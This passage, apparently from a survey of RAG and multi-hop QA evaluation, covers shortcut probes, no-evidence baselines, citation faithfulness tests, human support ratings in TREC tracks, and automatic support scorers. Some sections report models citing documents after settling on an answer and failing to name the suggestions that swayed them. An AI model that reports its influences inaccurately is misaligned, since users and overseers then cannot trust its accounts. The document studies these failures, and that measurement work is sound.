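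Such single-paragraph shortcuts are compatible with Yang and colleagues' manual check, in which only 6 of 100 HotpotQA questions needed just one paragraph. A system can guess "India" from one paragraph even though a reader would need both to justify it.

The 17.5 points are what is left after subtracting everything XLNet could have scored without connecting the paragraphs. XLNet may have connected them for some of the other questions too, since it doesn't necessarily use every shortcut available. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. If a model has learned that the cold war began in 1947, it can combine this with the paragraph about India, and the probe will still classify its reasoning as disconnected.

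The probe also shows a weakness in supporting-sentence scores, because a system can identify most of the right evidence without connecting it. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet directly on the altered contexts, it reached an F1 of 91.2 at identifying the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for the supporting sentences, although it never received both paragraphs together.

### Testing whether a system notices missing evidence

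Trivedi and colleagues then used the same kind of removal to make HotpotQA harder to exploit. Their sufficiency test gives the system three versions of each context:

| Paragraph removed | Required response |
|---|---|
| One supporting paragraph | "Insufficient" |
| The other supporting paragraph | "Insufficient" |
| One irrelevant paragraph | "Sufficient", with the answer |

Removing an irrelevant paragraph keeps the number of paragraphs equal, so the system can't distinguish the versions by length. The score for a question is the answer's F1 on the sufficient version if all three labels are right, and 0 otherwise. A system that always replies "insufficient" therefore scores 0.

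Disconnected reasoning works less well here. With the cold war paragraph missing, a system that treats the two facts separately may use a paragraph about a war that began in 1950, even though the year doesn't fit India's independence. When trained to exploit shortcuts, XLNet reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original task but only 40.7 with the sufficiency labels added. The single-paragraph version of XLNet lost 23 points with the labels. The 40.7 is still high because a system can sometimes get the labels right by checking for each paragraph separately.

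Memory distorts this test less than it distorts the probe, because the system has to judge what the text contains. But the test depends heavily on the annotations. If a question needs only one paragraph, or if an unmarked paragraph supplies the missing fact, a context labelled "insufficient" is actually sufficient, and a system that recognises this scores 0.

### Later models and misleading paragraphs

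XLNet's scores are now dated. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) applied the probe to Llama-2-13B, a 2023 language model that had not been trained specifically on HotpotQA. Its F1 was 68.7 on 4,174 original questions and 44.2 on 5,000 altered ones. These scores can't be subtracted as XLNet's were, because the two sets differ in size and the paper describes removing only the paragraph that links the question to the answer. The scores do show that a general language model can often answer without the linking paragraph, but not whether it used the remaining paragraph or what it learned in training. Llama 2 is also too old to represent current models.

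Bhuiya and colleagues also added invented evidence. One HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter* and the answer is Adam Dawes. They replaced two irrelevant paragraphs with invented ones. One describes *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and the other credits its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 had answered correctly before the change, but afterward it answered "Jonathan Fields", even though both supporting paragraphs were still there.

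Invented paragraphs of this kind lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points when given four of them. An older set of misleading paragraphs, which imitated the wording of the question but didn't form a connected chain, had no such effect (Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6). The models evidently followed connections between paragraphs but didn't check every detail.

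Bhuiya and colleagues checked 232 of the examples for contradictions between the real and invented paragraphs, which could have made the questions unanswerable, and discarded 13. The drop is fairly good evidence that the models relied on the context, because a model answering purely from memory would have been unlikely to name Jonathan Fields.

Dataset builders have tried to write questions that don't allow these shortcuts. *Superposition Prompting* (2024) describes MuSiQue as a collection of multi-step questions designed to make disconnected reasoning harder. But in *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024), one annotator read 100 samples based on MuSiQue and found that 9% of the questions could be answered by matching keywords. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

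### Comparison with a no-evidence baseline

The simplest way to estimate the contribution of memory is to ask the question without any evidence. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gave several language models the same questions under four conditions: no evidence, the full context, three retrieved chunks of text, and only the annotated supporting passages. These are the answer F1 scores for 200 HotpotQA questions:

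| Model | No evidence | Retrieved chunks | Full context | Supporting passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.241 | 0.590 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.301 | 0.558 | 0.689 | 0.795 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.291 | 0.561 | 0.668 | 0.791 |

The models scored between 0.24 and 0.30 when given only the question. Without such a baseline, the disconnected-reasoning probe can't distinguish answers recalled from memory from those reached through a shortcut in the text. If Llama-2-13B could also answer a similar share of HotpotQA questions without evidence, more than half of its 44.2 points on the altered contexts might not have depended on the remaining paragraphs.

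Xia then calculates how much of the possible benefit from evidence a system obtains. Let $S_{\text{no}}$ be the score without evidence, $S_{\text{sup}}$ the score with only the supporting passages, and $S_c$ the score in the condition of interest:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{sup}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

For Qwen2.5-14B with the full context, the table gives $(0.733-0.241)/(0.767-0.241) = 0.94$. Xia's published figure is 0.91 because it averages over groups of similar questions. With the retrieved chunks, the published figure is 0.64, so the search probably missed some of the necessary evidence.

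The ratio is meaningless if the supporting passages don't improve the score. This happened in 9 or 10 of the 38 groups for each model, all of them comparison questions, and Xia excluded those groups from the average. The models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on those groups without any evidence. Comparison questions often name both candidates, so a guess has a good chance of being right.

To rule out answers from memory, Xia also used computer-generated questions about invented facts. The same models scored at most 0.008 on these without evidence, so when they had the context, nearly every correct answer must have come from it.

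On real questions, the baseline corrects only the average score. A model that answers correctly both with and without a passage might have read the answer in the passage when it was provided and remembered it when it was not. Xia therefore claims only to measure how scores change with the evidence, not what caused any particular answer.

### Questions whose answers are absent

An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and ask questions that the documents don't answer, so that any answer is ungrounded. In a test of commercial products, do Rosario and colleagues asked 18 such questions, which they call "knowledge-gap canaries". Google's product answered almost every time, while OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's usually declined.

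Counted by question, the counts for CustomGPT.ai's and OpenAI's products are 3 and 4 out of 18, which is no real difference. Google's product clearly differs from both. Google's and OpenAI's products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's was not, because of an oversight that the researchers discovered afterwards.

Showing that a collection lacks an answer is harder than showing that it contains one. Do Rosario and colleagues found that the document collected for each of the 18 questions lacked the answer, and they infer that the whole collection lacks it too. That is likely for obscure facts, but a document collected for one question could still contain the answer to another. FEVER's annotators overlooked evidence in the same way.

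To penalize ungrounded answers, Do Rosario and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −4 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. Answering an absent-answer question always scores −4. Google's product had the highest accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but a lower average score, 0.793 against 0.862.

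The test identifies answers that can't have come from the documents, but it doesn't show that a product ignores its documents when they do contain the answer. When Google's product answered questions whose answers weren't in the documents, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 97% for its answers overall. The gap suggests that the documents usually helped, though some of it may be because those questions were harder.

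### Citations that follow copied words

A system can also choose an answer from memory and then look for a document to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. To try to detect it, they gave Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer with citations, questions from Natural Questions with five retrieved documents each. After the model answered, they copied a short cited phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document.

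| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Tampered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The abstract reports that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. This figure comes from one model in one of three conditions, and it measures how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered. The experiment doesn't measure what share of ordinary citations the model had added after choosing its answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the 57% figure as a finding about the citations of "current attributed RAG systems" in general.

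The 12% also covers only part of the data, since it is 116 of the 936 new answers that repeated the original phrase. The model repeated the phrase in only 63–70% of its new answers. If the 57% was calculated in the same way, it would fall to 36–40% of all cases, assuming that none of the answers without the phrase counted.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model, and added a control. They subtract the rate at which the model cites the same document without the copied words:

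$$\text{effect of copying} = \Pr(\text{cite} \mid \text{words added}) - \Pr(\text{cite} \mid \text{words not added})$$

For a retrieved document that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero, because removing the added words restores the original context and the model's settings ensured that it would repeat its original answer. The effect was 14.0% on Natural Questions (52 of 371 statements), 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two experiments differ in model, prompt, choice of words and denominator.

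The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. The researchers selected documents that the answer cited, so if any citation in the new answer counts, the citation rate was 100% without the copied words and 79–90% with them. When they counted only citations for the copied statement, the effect was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the three models' rates were between 12.8% and 14.7%, about the same as the base model's. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

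If copying a few words of an answer into another passage moves the citation there, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from, but the move doesn't prove that the original citation was post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may have been following instructions, since their prompt told it to answer using only the passages and the altered passage contained the words of the answer. They didn't read the cases to see how often this explanation fits. A more direct test would change the relevant information in the cited document and check whether the statement changes too. Wallat and colleagues list a version of this among the conditions for a faithful citation, but their experiment tests a different condition.

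### Whether models name what influenced them

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured influence separately and then compared it with what the model reported. They gave a model a question together with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. They then removed the information and asked the question four more times. Repeating the question matters because a model's answers can vary by chance. Let $n$ be the number of those four replies that still gave the suggested answer:

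- The information was influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present and $n$ was 0 or 1.
- It was not influential if the model gave a different answer with it present, or if $n$ was 3 or 4.
- The case was left out if the model gave the suggested answer and $n$ was 2.

The prompt required the model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". A faithful report names the information if it influenced the answer and omits it otherwise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for these two kinds of case, so a model that always names the information, or never does, scores 0.50.

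Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, with both correct and wrong suggestions from a user. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. Some of the results were:

| Model | Named when influential | Named when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
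| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |

GPT-5 mini named influential suggestions most often, but it named the others almost as often, so its reports carried little information.

These results shouldn't be applied directly to citations, because a user's suggestion isn't a retrieved document. Zhou and colleagues tested passages only on smaller open models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, made the opposite error and often named a passage that hadn't affected its answer. Its balanced accuracy on passages was 0.66, which rose to between 0.77 and 0.84 after training on reports corrected to match the removal tests. On user suggestions it rose from 0.49 to 0.86, so models can learn to report influence much better than they do by default.

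"Not influential" here means only that removing the information didn't change the answer. If a model would give the same answer without a passage but is more confident with it, the passage counts as not influential even though the model used it.

### Reliance on text that gives no support

A user who says "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" offers no evidence for X, but can still change a model's answer. Documents can also change an answer without supporting it. GPT-4 answered correctly without the invented paragraphs, so they caused its wrong answer, "Jonathan Fields". A removal test would therefore show a large effect, and a citation to those paragraphs would accurately report what the model relied on. But they don't support the answer, because the question is about a game by Bally Midway and *Road Blaster* is by Atari.

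A removal test could give the same result for the footnote about *The Guns of Navarone*. Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation avoids this problem by requiring support as well as a causal effect. Removing a document and rerunning the system can establish only the effect. To judge support, someone has to compare the document's content with the question and the answer.

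## Human ratings of support

When a dataset has no annotated evidence, an evaluator can show people an answer and a source and ask whether the source supports the answer. Even careful readers may disagree, because they interpret the answer differently, allow different amounts of background knowledge, or differ on whether a mostly supported answer counts as supported. A rating protocol is meant to settle these questions in advance.

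### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed a protocol called "Attributable to Identified Sources". A statement passes if a typical reader would agree that it holds "according to" the source, whether or not the source is right.

Many answers aren't complete statements, so the rater has to interpret them first. In one example, a system has named *Wonderwall Music* as George Harrison's first solo album. The user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". In context this means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues call such a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but can stand alone, an explicature. If $s$ is the answer, $c$ its context in the conversation, $E(c,s)$ the explicature and $P$ the source, then:

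$$\text{attributable} = 1 \ \text{ if } E(c,s) \text{ is clear and "according to } P,\ E(c,s)\text{" holds, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the answer. A search for "25" would also match this passage, but only because he was born on the 25th.

The answer "The Guns of Navarone", expanded in the same way, means that the Dodecanese Campaign inspired that film. The footnote doesn't mention the campaign, so it doesn't support the answer.

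Raters work in two stages:

1. They read the conversation and the answer without the source, and decide whether all the information in the answer is clear.
2. If it is, they see the source and decide whether it supports all of that information.

Rashkin and colleagues hide the source in the first stage because people are cooperative readers and would use it to work out what a vague answer meant. In the second stage, a single unsupported detail fails the whole answer. For example, one gold answer says that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. It fails because the passage names the musical but not the year.

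The test doesn't measure relevance. One system was asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and it listed the bands at the forefront of the movement. Raters correctly accepted this as supported, although it doesn't answer the question.

Nine full-time annotators rated the items, after pilot rounds in which they had to justify each decision in writing. Five of them rated each item, and the majority decided its final rating. Even with practice, a rating took an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary.

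As a check, Rashkin and colleagues compared versions of T5, an older language model, on 200 examples from QReCC, a dataset of conversational questions. When the model received the relevant passage, raters found that the passage supported 87–88% of its clear answers. When the model received only the conversation, they found that the passage supported 22–25%. The large drop is reassuring, but a rating of support can't establish that a model relied on the passage, since some answers were rated as supported even when the model never had it.

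### How well raters agreed

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match. It can be high merely because nearly everything is supported, so researchers often correct it for chance. With $A_o$ as the observed agreement and $A_e$ as the agreement expected by chance, the usual form is:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both have this form but estimate $A_e$ differently. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for Rashkin and colleagues' raters:

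| Dataset | Clear: matching pairs | Clear: alpha | Supported: matching pairs | Supported: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC (conversational questions) | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversation) | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| ToTTo (descriptions of tables) | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Raters agreed fairly well on support throughout. They had more trouble deciding whether a news summary was clear, probably because many summaries came from headline-style highlights that assume the reader has seen the article.

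Agreement figures corrected for chance can also mislead. In *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for evaluating RAG systems, two people disagreed on only 1 of 30 support judgements, but their kappa was 0. One of them had marked everything as supported, so the agreement expected by chance was also 29 in 30, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. When unsupported cases are this rare, kappa gives almost no information about the raters, so readers also need the raw agreement and the label counts.

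Some disagreements came from the text itself. One answer said that Ann Veneman had received an award in 2009, but the source credited the award to "she" and mentioned only "veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the answer because they couldn't be sure that this was the same person. Rashkin and colleagues also describe a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to judge the statement supported, the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

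Rashkin and colleagues wrote rules for such cases into the instructions, such as when a surname is enough. Rules make raters more consistent, but another team could reasonably choose different ones.

Two of the researchers also rated 50 QReCC examples and 50 news summaries and agreed on a verdict for each. Individual raters' support judgements matched this verdict 78% of the time on QReCC and 86% on the summaries, less often than the raters matched one another. The researchers were stricter, and most of the QReCC disagreements involved names. The raters therefore shared a lenient reading of the rule, which we could not detect by comparing them only with one another.

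### The TREC 2024 support study

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared people with a language-model judge on a much larger scale. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its 2024 RAG track, systems wrote long answers to open-ended questions, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, and cited passages for each sentence. NIST's assessors judged 45 submissions on 36 topics. They had three labels:

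- **Full support:** the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage supports none of it. A sentence without a citation gets this label automatically.

Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision averages these scores over the citations, and weighted recall averages them over all the sentences. If one sentence has full support, another has partial support and a third has no citation, precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. To cover more topics, the assessors judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, so a sentence whose evidence was in the second passage lost credit.

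The scale is coarse. A sentence with one unsupported detail out of ten gets the same half point as a sentence with nine. It also has no label for contradiction, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a sentence misreports its source or has an irrelevant citation.

Thakur and colleagues had assessors judge 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 pairs and could change it. Their final labels matched GPT-4o's exactly for 56% of the pairs judged from scratch and 72% of the pairs judged with its label visible. The table breaks this down, and some of its figures are calculated from the published totals.

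| Assessor's label | GPT-4o's label | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-4o | Same as assessor | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| None | Partial | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| Partial | Full | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Full | Partial | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| None | Full | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| Partial | None | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Full | None | 1.5% | 1.3% |

In both conditions, when GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed, GPT-4o usually gave the higher support rating. When the assessors worked from scratch, they found no support for 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none for 18%, so the choice of judge alone could roughly halve the reported rate of unsupported citations.

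The ranking of the systems changed much less. Kendall's tau between the rankings based on the assessors' scores and on GPT-4o's was above 0.79. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the two judges disagreed on the order of roughly one pair in ten.

### Why seeing the label may raise agreement

The rise from 56% to 72% is not good evidence that editing gives better labels. An assessor who sees a label before deciding may stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose assessors simply accepted GPT-4o's label in a share $d$ of cases and judged the rest as they would have from scratch. Agreement would then be:

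$$d + (1-d) \times 0.56$$

This reaches 0.72 when $d$ is about 0.37. If raters accepted the label without further thought in just over a third of cases, that would produce the whole increase, even if no label became more accurate.

The pattern of disagreements fits this explanation. Disagreements of one step on the scale fell by almost half, while cases where GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support stayed at about 6%. Thakur and colleagues also think assessors accepted GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong.

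But the label may also have helped. Assessors working from scratch sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage, and a label of "full support" would prompt them to look again. The topics also differed between the conditions, and the second set may have been easier. To separate these explanations, a study would have to give both groups the same pairs and include some deliberately wrong labels to measure how often assessors accept them.

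### Judging the disagreements again

Thakur and colleagues then sampled 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, and asked another person to judge them from scratch. On the topics that assessors had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. On the edited topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

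The result is weaker than it sounds because the sample includes only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. Where they agreed, the new judge would match both or neither, so GPT-4o's lead of about 20 points on 44% of the from-scratch pairs would be about 9 points over all of them. The kappas (0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors) come from the same selected sample and can't be compared with kappas from ordinary agreement studies.

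The three judges also tended to choose different labels. In this sample, GPT-4o rated about half of the sentences partially supported, the assessors most often chose "no support" (47%), and the new judge rated 50% fully supported. If the new judge's standard was right, the other two were too strict on many of these pairs. With only one extra person, we can't tell whether that standard was better than the assessors'.

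A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more strongly (kappa 0.60 on the from-scratch topics), but this may only be because both models tend to assign "partial support".

Both human assessors and GPT-4o made mistakes when judging support. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Assessors also sometimes accepted sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already knew the facts. Some of the human errors were oversights that a second reading can correct. GPT-4o tended to miss unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and it rated passages as partial support when they only shared the sentence's theme.

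### Later TREC results

The track ran again the next year with longer questions and the same three labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared NIST's assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The two again ranked the systems similarly, with much more scatter on individual questions. So the close match between rankings wasn't limited to GPT-4o or to the first year's topics.

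*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to write reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. A sentence counted as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it on its own. This is stricter than Rashkin and colleagues' definition, which lets several parts of a source support a statement together. For example, a sentence that takes one fact from each of two articles and cites both would not count as supported under the RAGTIME rule.

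The assessors judged far fewer sentences to be supported than the track's automatic scorer did. For one system, the scorer found 96% of the sentences supported and the assessors 56%. The assessors rated no system above 64%. Lawrie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that citation accuracy is "quickly becoming a solved" problem, which fits the automatic scores much better than the human ones. For sentence support, Kendall's tau between the assessors' and the scorer's rankings of the systems was 0.66, so the two rankings ordered about one in six pairs of systems differently.

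The track needed 25,032 human judgements, but an error in assigning the work left 7,961 undone, and GPT-5 mini supplied those. On 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision and recall against the human labels were both about 0.81. Lawrie and colleagues checked a small sample themselves and report that their agreement with the assessors was similar. They say the reliability of the labels needs more investigation.

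To find out how much the filled-in labels mattered, they recalculated the scores with every missing judgement counted as "supported", and then as "not supported". The published ranking had a tau of 0.91 with the "not supported" ranking but only 0.48 with the "supported" one, so GPT-5 mini had evidently rejected most of the missing pairs. If people would have accepted many of those pairs, the ranking could have looked quite different.

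### Whether the cited sentences help readers

Readers can also rate how useful they find a system's evidence. Schuff and his co-authors asked readers to do this for HotpotQA because they doubted that sentence F1 and joint F1 reflect how useful a list of supporting sentences is to a reader.

One of their complaints was that a system can list sentences that don't contain its answer. The selection for the Malfunkshun question that left out the only sentence naming the band is such a case, and it had an F1 of 0.889. To detect this, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, introduced an answer-location score, which measures how closely a system's answers are coupled to its listed sentences. Let $A$ be the number of answers, $I$ the number located inside the listed sentences, and $O$ the number located elsewhere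 in the context:

$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O}$$

If 80 of 100 answers are inside the listed sentences and 20 are outside, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. An answer outside the list lowers the score more than a missing one, because it also raises the denominator. Some answers count as neither inside nor outside, such as an article's title, which systems can't list.

The score requires no gold answer and no marked sentences, so it can also assess the evidence for a wrong answer. But it checks only where the answer appears, so it counts a sentence that mentions the answer for an unrelated reason. A system can also get a perfect score by listing every sentence in the context.

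The 2020 paper compared an existing system with two modified versions in a study with 40 participants. One version had to choose its answer using only the sentences it had selected. It had a lower joint F1 than the original (50.7 against 52.5) but a higher LocA (0.71 against 0.60), and readers were less likely to mistake its wrong answers for right ones. Ranking the three systems by LocA, but not by joint F1, gave the same order as ranking them by how well readers avoided this mistake. With only three systems, two unrelated scores have a one-in-six chance of giving the same order.

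In a larger follow-up, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) recruited 75 crowdworkers to rate ten real systems from HotpotQA's public leaderboard and five synthetic ones. The synthetic systems combined gold or random answers with gold sentences, random sentences or the whole context. Each participant saw one system's answers to 25 questions, so each system had five raters. For every question, participants rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them judge that, and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached its answer. Afterwards they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

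Most correlations between the automatic scores and these ratings were below 0.5 on Kendall's tau. Joint F1 had a moderate correlation with how well readers thought they understood the system. The gold answers with the gold sentences, which have a perfect joint F1, scored lower on usability than seven real systems. They also scored slightly lower than the gold answers with all the sentences from ten articles, which have a joint F1 of 0.12. Each usability score is based on five people, so the small differences mean little, but a score that tracked usability well should not have put these two synthetic systems so far apart.

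Schuff and colleagues also calculated the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, which they moved forward through the leaderboard's history. The correlation fell from moderately positive to weak, and for some ratings it became negative. They attribute the fall to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimize for it.

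That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. There were only ten real systems, and each window contained only some of them. In a group of five, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2. Later systems on a leaderboard also tend to have similar scores, so chance has more influence on their order. Chance could therefore lower a correlation even if nobody had tuned a system to the measure.

These results don't show that sentence F1 is a bad measure of support, because the participants didn't rate support. One participant could see why the model had chosen its answer but complained that the explanation "doesn't provide any useful info in reality". Readers may find a list of sentences tiring even when it proves the answer, and a fluent but irrelevant passage may make them more confident. To test sentence F1 as a measure of support, the researchers would have had to ask participants whether the listed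 sentences establish the answer. Even then, the ratings would probably have varied, because HotpotQA's own workers often marked different sentences for the same question.

### When raters disagree

Adding raters helps if the disagreements come from slips, such as overlooking a line in a long passage. Suppose each rater independently makes a mistake with probability $e$. Two raters then disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. On QReCC, pairs of ratings disagreed 11% of the time, which gives an $e$ of about 6%. A majority of five such raters would be wrong on about 2 answers in 1,000.

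Raters matched the expert verdicts 78% of the time. If slips were the only source of error and the expert verdicts were correct, the figure would have been about 94%. The expert sample was small, but the gap is wide, and most of the disagreements could be traced to how the source named people. The raters and the experts were applying different standards, and a hundred more raters with the same training would have applied the same standard as these raters.

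Raters can apply different standards even within a team. In *SimInter* (2026), three people rated whether evidence supported the claims of a simulated user. One gave the top rating, "Supported", to 24.8% of the claims, far less often than the other two. The paper attributes this difference to its instructions, which didn't specify how much explicit evidence the top rating required.

Unclear answers also make support harder to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged 80 claims from systems that write long answers with citations. Their verdicts on whether a claim was fully supported matched a language-model judge's 69% of the time. Leaving out one system, whose claims were hard to interpret, raised agreement to 75%. Rashkin and colleagues' first stage would have removed some of these claims before anyone judged their support.

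Agreement between raters helps identify which labels are reliable. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), an expert checked citation labels on which two annotators had independently agreed and found that they were almost always correct. *SCORE* (2026) reports that many mismatches between people and automatic scorers occurred on questions where the people had disagreed with each other. An evaluator can treat the unanimous cases as reliable and test systems on them, as long as the report also gives the number of contested cases, because dropping those cases without saying so would make both the systems and the raters look better than they are.

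When raters disagree, a majority vote produces a label but hides the reason for the split. Raters voted three to two that the answer about Ann Veneman was unsupported. More votes would give a better estimate of how many readers accept a surname as enough support. The evaluator has to decide before rating starts whether it should be enough, based on the answer's purpose.

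## Automatic support scorers tested against human labels

Rashkin and colleagues' raters took over a minute to judge each conversational answer, which is too slow for scoring a hundred thousand answers. Automatic scorers use a program instead, and many need only the answer and its context, so they work on datasets without answer spans, supporting sentences or gold answers. They return a number for how well two texts fit together, and evaluators have to check that number against human ratings before treating it as a measure of support.

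### Counting words shared with the context

Researchers who build dialogue systems adapted token F1 for this purpose by putting the source passage in place of the gold answer. They call the result Knowledge-F1, or K-F1. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) proposed dropping the recall half, which leaves K-Precision, the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the passage. If the answer has $|a|$ tokens, the passage has $|k|$, and they share $n$:

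$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{n}{|a|}, \qquad \text{K-F1} = \frac{2n}{|a|+|k|}$$

Suppose a 100-word passage gives Berlin as Germany's capital and a system replies "Berlin". K-Precision is 1, but K-F1 is only 2/101, or 0.02. A 50-word reply with 30 words from the passage and 20 invented ones has a K-Precision of 0.60 and a K-F1 of 0.40. That K-F1 is twenty times the right answer's. Even if every word of a reply comes from the passage, K-F1 can't reach 0.5 until the reply is a third as long as the passage.

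In one study, four language models of the time (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) were given passages containing the answer, and people marked whether the passage fully supported each reply. Over 544 replies, the rank correlation with the human labels was −0.10 for K-F1 and 0.50 for K-Precision. When prompted to make the same judgement, GPT-4 reached 0.55 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.24.

A correlation of 0.50 allows considerable disagreement about individual replies, and the level of the score is hard to interpret. People found 85% of the replies fully supported, but GPT-3.5's average K-Precision on Natural Questions was 65.5%. Most of the unmatched words were probably paraphrases or ordinary connecting words. Flan-T5 averaged 94.0%, but it tended to reply with just a name or a date, so part of its lead may come from this terse style.

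For a one-word answer, K-Precision is the same test as an answer-in-context match and has the same weakness. "The Guns of Navarone" has a K-Precision of 1 against the footnote, even though the footnote doesn't mention the Dodecanese Campaign.

### Entailment scores and claim counts

An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for natural language inference) takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used one to score whole answers. Let $Y$ be the set of sentences in the answer and $D$ the set of passages offered as evidence:

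$$\text{entailment score} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{s \in Y}\ \max_{d \in D}\ \Pr(d \text{ entails } s)$$

For each sentence, the program takes the highest probability that any passage entails it, then averages these probabilities over the answer. An answer with two sentences that score 0.9 and 0.6 gets 0.75. Gao and colleagues first rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, much as Rashkin and colleagues' raters had to do mentally.

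Because only the best passage counts, extra passages can raise the score but never lower it. A sentence that combines one fact from each of two passages may score badly against both, even though the two passages together prove it.

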